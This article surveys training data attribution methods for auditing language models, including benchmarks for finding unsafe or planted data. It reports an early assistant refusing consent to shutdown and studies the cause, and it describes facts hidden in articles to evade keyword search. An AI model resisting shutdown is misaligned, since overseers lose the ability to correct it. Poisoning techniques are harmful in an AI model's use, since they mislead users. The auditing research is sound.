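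In *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate the effect of a new training order from a single run. They save the parameters after every batch and calculate how each batch would have changed the model at each checkpoint. They then replay the batches in the new order, correcting each change for the difference between the new parameters and the saved ones. This avoids repeated training, but the number of calculations grows with the square of the number of batches, so 1,000 batches require a million batch calculations, about as many as 1,000 complete runs. The method therefore saves computing power only for comparing a very large number of orders, as Yang and colleagues do when they search for a good one.

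All these simulators take the sequence of training examples as given. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) deals with systems whose behavior affects what data they train on next. Removing one example there can also change the later examples, so a simulation that keeps the rest of the sequence fixed doesn't capture the full effect of the removal.

### Which run is the question about?

Runs on the same data differ partly because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are often random. *f-INE* (2025) finds that the loss on a given test example can vary considerably from run to run. If removing a training example changes the loss by 0.1, the effect is clear when runs differ by 0.01 but hardly detectable when they differ by 1. *f-INE* therefore defines an example's influence by how easily one can distinguish the distribution of attribution scores with the example in the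 training set from the distribution without it. Other work on distributional attribution studies how the training data affects the range of outputs that repeated runs would produce. An example could matter in this sense even if it left the average loss unchanged, for instance by making some runs much better and others much worse.

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) separate two questions: how a new model would turn out on average without an example, and how a particular model would have turned out without it. No method can perfectly predict an individual new run from its data, because part of the outcome is chance. For the second question, they fix the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, so it has an exact answer. Simfluence lies between the two, because it takes the order of the examples into account but fits each A and B to twenty different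 runs.

MAGIC works backward through every step of a training run to calculate how the final loss would change if each example had slightly more or less weight. To test these predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained. For a 2-billion-parameter language model trained on instructions, the predicted and true losses had a rank correlation of 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. This correlation compares different training sets for the same query, so a method can't score well just by predicting which queries are hard. But MAGIC also predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of its individual examples. A random 1% of the data will rarely contain all hundred pages about nostrils, so the test doesn't show how well MAGIC would predict the effect of removing them together.

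In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on small models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the calculation overflowed and left 44.7% of the scores unusable. After they fixed the overflow, the correlation between MAGIC's predictions and the results of retraining was still only about 0.2. Over stretches of 100 steps, it was between 0.86 and 0.99 for their larger model. But when they scored the same blocks of text in runs with a different random seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings had a correlation of at most 0.09 across runs. Guu and colleagues' runs may have been more alike, since all the runs in each setting started from the same trained model and reused a small pool of examples.

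Patterns across whole types of data did carry over between runs. Worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts were more than twice as common as normal in both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. This means that the model is sensitive to these types of data, not that they help overall. To measure the overall benefit, Lee and colleagues removed one type at a time and continued training. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of random data instead. The worked examples had the same format as the test problems, so the model may have lacked practice with the format as well as with the arithmetic.

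## What attribution offers someone auditing a model

An auditor, working inside or outside the company that built a model, checks it for errors and dangerous behavior. Attribution could help an auditor find wrong or harmful training examples, decide which data to add or remove, and explain why the model behaved as it did. Researchers other than Guu connected attribution to safety, notably at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In the 2023 interview with No Priors, Guu mentioned safer agents and training data attribution in the same sentence, but as two separate unsolved problems.

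### Finding mislabeled and harmful examples

Until 2022, researchers had mainly used attribution methods to clean data, as Akyürek and colleagues noted. TracIn shows how this works. Pruthi and colleagues ranked training examples by their influence on their own loss, so the same example z serves as both training example and query:

TracIn(z, z) = Σₖ ηₖ ‖∇L(z, θₖ)‖²

Here ‖∇L‖ is the length of the gradient. The score is high if, at many checkpoints, the model would still have to change a lot to fit the example. A photo of a frog labeled "truck" tends to score high, because the correctly labeled frogs push the model toward "frog". A person then works down the ranking and corrects the wrong labels. Since there is no separate query, the auditor doesn't need to have seen the model make a mistake.

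Pruthi and colleagues' test with planted errors gives an idea of how much work this saves. A reviewer would find wrong labels on more than four in ten photos in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with one in ten in a random sample. The errors were plausible because each mislabeled photo had the incorrect label to which a model trained on the correct data gave the highest probability.

A high score only means that an example is unusual, though. In a web collection, an accurate table of chess openings might rank as high as a page of nonsense. The ranking also won't pick out the hundred pages that repeat the 45-minute figure, because once the model has learned the figure, their gradients on it are short. An auditor who already suspects the figure can use it as a query, but Guu and colleagues warn that influence functions split the credit among redundant examples, so each page may still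 rank low.

*DATE-LM* tests how well attribution methods find unsafe training data. Its dataset mixes fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations. The methods rank these examples by their influence on other unsafe examples. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks above every safe one and under 0.01 for a random ranking. A harder version adds safe refusals of harmful requests, which developers often include in training data to make a model safer.

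| Method | Ordinary conversations | With refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Wildguard, a safety classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| LESS, 1-billion-parameter model | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| EK-FAC, same model | 0.571 | 0.313 |
| Representation similarity, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, same 8-billion-parameter model | 0.627 | 0.372 |

LESS compares the directions of gradients, and EK-FAC is a version of influence functions. Representation similarity, which *DATE-LM* counts as a baseline, compares the model's internal representations of two texts. It was the best method on ordinary conversations, but when refusals were added it fell well behind Wildguard, a language model trained to recognize unsafe content. Wildguard's score hardly changed. OpenAI's moderation tool, another classifier, scored only 0.269 on the easier version.

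In theory, attribution should have an advantage on the harder version, because training on a refusal should make an unsafe answer less likely, which would make the refusal an opponent. But the methods ranked many refusals near the top, apparently because they resemble the unsafe examples in style. An auditor who deleted the top of such a list could remove some of the data that keeps the model safe. Still, a classifier only judges whether a text is unsafe, and the auditor may want to know whether that text made this model unsafe. *DATE-LM* also reports that models became safer when retrained without the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest, which is more direct evidence that those examples had made them less safe.

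Attribution did better at finding planted false facts. Searching for shared words was less useful when, for example, the training texts replaced Microsoft with Google. On the 1-billion-parameter model, LESS placed 50% of the relevant texts in its top 50, compared with 31% for BM25, which searches for shared words. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the best attribution method found 62.6% and BM25 found 31.3%, but representation similarity found 62.5% without computing any gradients.

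Someone who wants to plant false information could go further than swapping names and hide it in an article on an unrelated subject. *DataDignity* has a language model write such articles, each hiding a given fact once, for instance in a footnote, a caption or the first letters of successive sentences. The instructions require that a simple keyword search miss the fact. An attribution method could still find the article, but only if the hidden fact changed the audited model's answers.

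### Deciding which data to add or remove

Simfluence is the part of Guu's work most relevant to this decision, because it lets a developer simulate a training run without the data in question. Guu and colleagues point out that the simulator could predict any metric a developer can measure during training, such as average accuracy over many questions. An auditor might choose the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. However, the published experiments tested only predictions of loss in small fine-tuning runs.

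Guu has since claimed a larger role in choosing data, describing himself as the developer of one of the key methods behind Gemini's pretraining data strategy. His description mentions data ablations and scaling laws, but not Simfluence. A data ablation compares models trained with and without some kind of data, much like a retraining test on a whole category. A scaling law predicts how a large model will perform from the results of smaller ones. Binbin Xiong, a coauthor of the 2022 paper, also works on Gemini's pretraining data, including how to estimate its value, according to the Leanpub author biography *Binbin Xiong*. Neither description presents the work as a continuation of Guu's papers.

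In public tests, attribution has so far been a weak guide to choosing data. *DATE-LM* used several methods to select web text for a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model, trained the model on each selection for 200 more steps, and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks. When training started from the later of two checkpoints, random selection gave an average of 49.83. Gradient similarity and BM25 both gave 50.26, although gradient similarity took eleven times as much computing power. A classifier for educational text gave 50.63 and took only 7% more computing power than random selection. The differences might grow over a longer run, since 200 steps can't change a model much.

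*DATE-LM* chose instruction data for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model to improve it on one of three benchmarks at a time. LESS and gradient similarity both scored below the average of three random selections on every benchmark. In three of these six comparisons, they scored below even the worst random selection, so chance alone doesn't explain this very well. A weighted version of representation similarity beat the random average on two benchmarks and matched it on the third.

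*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* argues that developers should use attribution to find a property that explains why the top-ranked documents helped, rather than train on those documents. They would test the property by changing the data, then turn it into a filter that takes little compute to run on new text. This is a position paper without new experiments. Its main example is a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues, who used EK-FAC to trace a small language model's toxic output to its training data. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

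The document scores had failed to separate toxic passages from common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted each token's influence on non-toxic text and kept only dense clusters of high-scoring tokens, about 2% of the total. Penalizing these tokens during pretraining reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, a much better result than deleting documents, and it held for models with up to 1 billion parameters. But the larger models trained on the same text, so it isn't clear whether the approach would work on new data. It's also unclear whether a simple classifier for toxic words would have done as well.

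The position paper says its claim would be refuted if filters derived from attribution did no better than ordinary classifiers on new text, given the same total computing power, including the computing power used to discover the filter. It also warns that a map of where a model's abilities came from would help someone trying to poison the data as well as someone auditing the model.

### Why did the model ask not to be shut down?

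Suppose a chatbot says that it doesn't want to be turned off. A blog post, *Influence functions*, asks whether such a model has learned that staying in operation is a good general strategy for reaching a goal, or whether its training data contains many texts in which AIs ask not to be shut down. The answer matters to an auditor because a general strategy could also affect what the model does in situations that its training data doesn't describe.

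*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, a 2023 Anthropic study by Grosse, Bae and colleagues, applied influence functions to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One output studied was a reply from an early version of Anthropic's assistant. When told that an experiment was over and asked to consent to being shut down, the assistant refused and wrote that it enjoyed living and learning.

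To score training texts for such large models, Grosse and colleagues had to approximate the Hessian, using EK-FAC. This method treats each layer separately and approximates that layer's part of the Hessian by combining two smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full table would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have a million each. EK-FAC then corrects the approximation by estimating the curvature separately in each of a million directions. The team also processed dozens of queries together, so they had to compute each training text's gradient only once per group.

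They cite Simfluence among several papers that found influence functions inaccurate for modern networks. They respond by reinterpreting a score as an estimate of how the finished model would change if it trained a little more on a text while a penalty kept its parameters and other predictions close to their current values. The score therefore describes how sensitive the finished model is to the text, and may miss a text that mattered mainly because it changed how the model learned from later ones.

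For the smallest model, the top 20 texts shared short phrases with the query but little meaning. One was about bishops in colonial America, and another included the claim that a government had no right to "continue existing". For the largest model, the top text was a science fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, is sorry that the crew can't stay. The next was about a man close to death in a desert. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) reports that when Grosse and colleagues translated the query into Korean and Turkish, the same English texts still had influence, especially in larger models, which shared words can't explain.

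Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was imitating, at a fairly abstract level, descriptions of how certain characters behave, rather than copying sentences or carrying out a sophisticated plan. They found no near-identical sentences in the training data, even though part of their search favored texts that shared words with the query. For two other queries, in which the assistant played a power-seeking AI, they found mostly articles about the dangers of advanced AI.

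This makes plain copying unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a general strategy. A model could learn that survival is useful for almost any goal from the same stories about Hal and the man in the desert, so both explanations predict a similar list. Retraining without fiction about AI would be a more direct test, but it is hardly practical for a model with 52 billion parameters. A small model would be easier to retrain, but it was influenced by such different texts that the result might not apply to the large one.

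The study also leaves out fine-tuning, which could matter a great deal. The reply came from an assistant that Anthropic had fine-tuned, while the scores came from models that had only been pretrained. Fine-tuning may have made the assistant more likely to talk about its own wishes, and no list of pretraining texts would show that. The search also covered only a fraction of the pretraining data, so it probably missed some texts with even more influence.

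Even a complete search could miss texts because of their word order. Grosse and colleagues tested the invented statement "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". Texts influenced it strongly when they gave the office before the name, but much less when they gave the name first. Deleting the office from the name-first texts didn't change their influence, so it came from the name alone. The researchers caution that real training might still connect the two orders in ways that influence functions don't capture.

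### Looking at the data or inside the model

Researchers use attribution to look for the causes of a behavior in the training data, and mechanistic interpretability to look for them inside the network, by working out what individual units and small circuits do. Anthropic describes the two as complementary, since interpretability works from the parts upward while attribution starts from a behavior of the whole model. Starting from behavior lets researchers study a large model directly, without first understanding its parts.

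In the 2023 interview, Guu praised work of the second kind, particularly ROME, a method for editing a model's weights. Its developers changed a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then also named the tower as the tallest structure in Rome. Guu explained that a fact appears in many places in a collection of text and an editor has to change every one, whereas this kind of "model surgery" can update related knowledge together.

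An edit to the weights could correct the model's 45-minute figure without anyone finding the hundred pages. But it wouldn't show where the error came from, and the next model trained on those pages could learn it again. Attribution could lead the auditor to the pages, but the developer would still have to retrain or edit the model, so an auditor would want both attribution and editing.

*Concept Influence* (2026) combines them. Ordinary influence functions need a particular output as the query, so an auditor worried about flattery in general would have to pick one flattering reply. *Concept Influence* instead uses a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the whole concept, to find which training examples push the model in that direction. One way to find the direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads that activity.

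FAR.AI, a research organization, tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow subject makes a model behave badly well beyond that subject. Some simpler techniques approximate the same calculation and run more than 20 times as fast as gradient-based methods. *Concept Influence* reports that they perform about as well when the training data and the test are on closely related subjects. In emergent misalignment, the bad behavior spreads to unrelated subjects, so an auditor might not be able to rely on the faster techniques there.

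### What the auditor needs access to

Most of these methods assume that the auditor has what the developer has.

| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| BM25 | The training text |
| Influence functions | The training text and the final parameters |
| TracIn | The training text, saved checkpoints and learning rates |
| Simfluence-Linear | The examples used at each step and the query's loss, ideally from several runs |
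| Retraining test | The training text, the training setup and enough computing power to repeat the run |

Simfluence doesn't need access to the model's parameters, which might suit a developer who wants to keep them secret. But the auditor would have to choose the queries before training and trust that the developer's records of the losses were complete.

An outsider who has a model's parameters but not its training data can still use attribution. Pruthi and colleagues note that TracIn can score a text that was never in the training set, as if the model had trained on it at each checkpoint. Grosse and colleagues did much the same with their sentences about Astrobia. An auditor could write or collect texts about AIs resisting shutdown and measure which kinds would push the model toward that behavior. A high score would show that the model is sensitive to such a text, but not that it had ever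 trained on one. Someone who can only send questions to a chatbot can't compute gradients, and can't run BM25 either without the training data.
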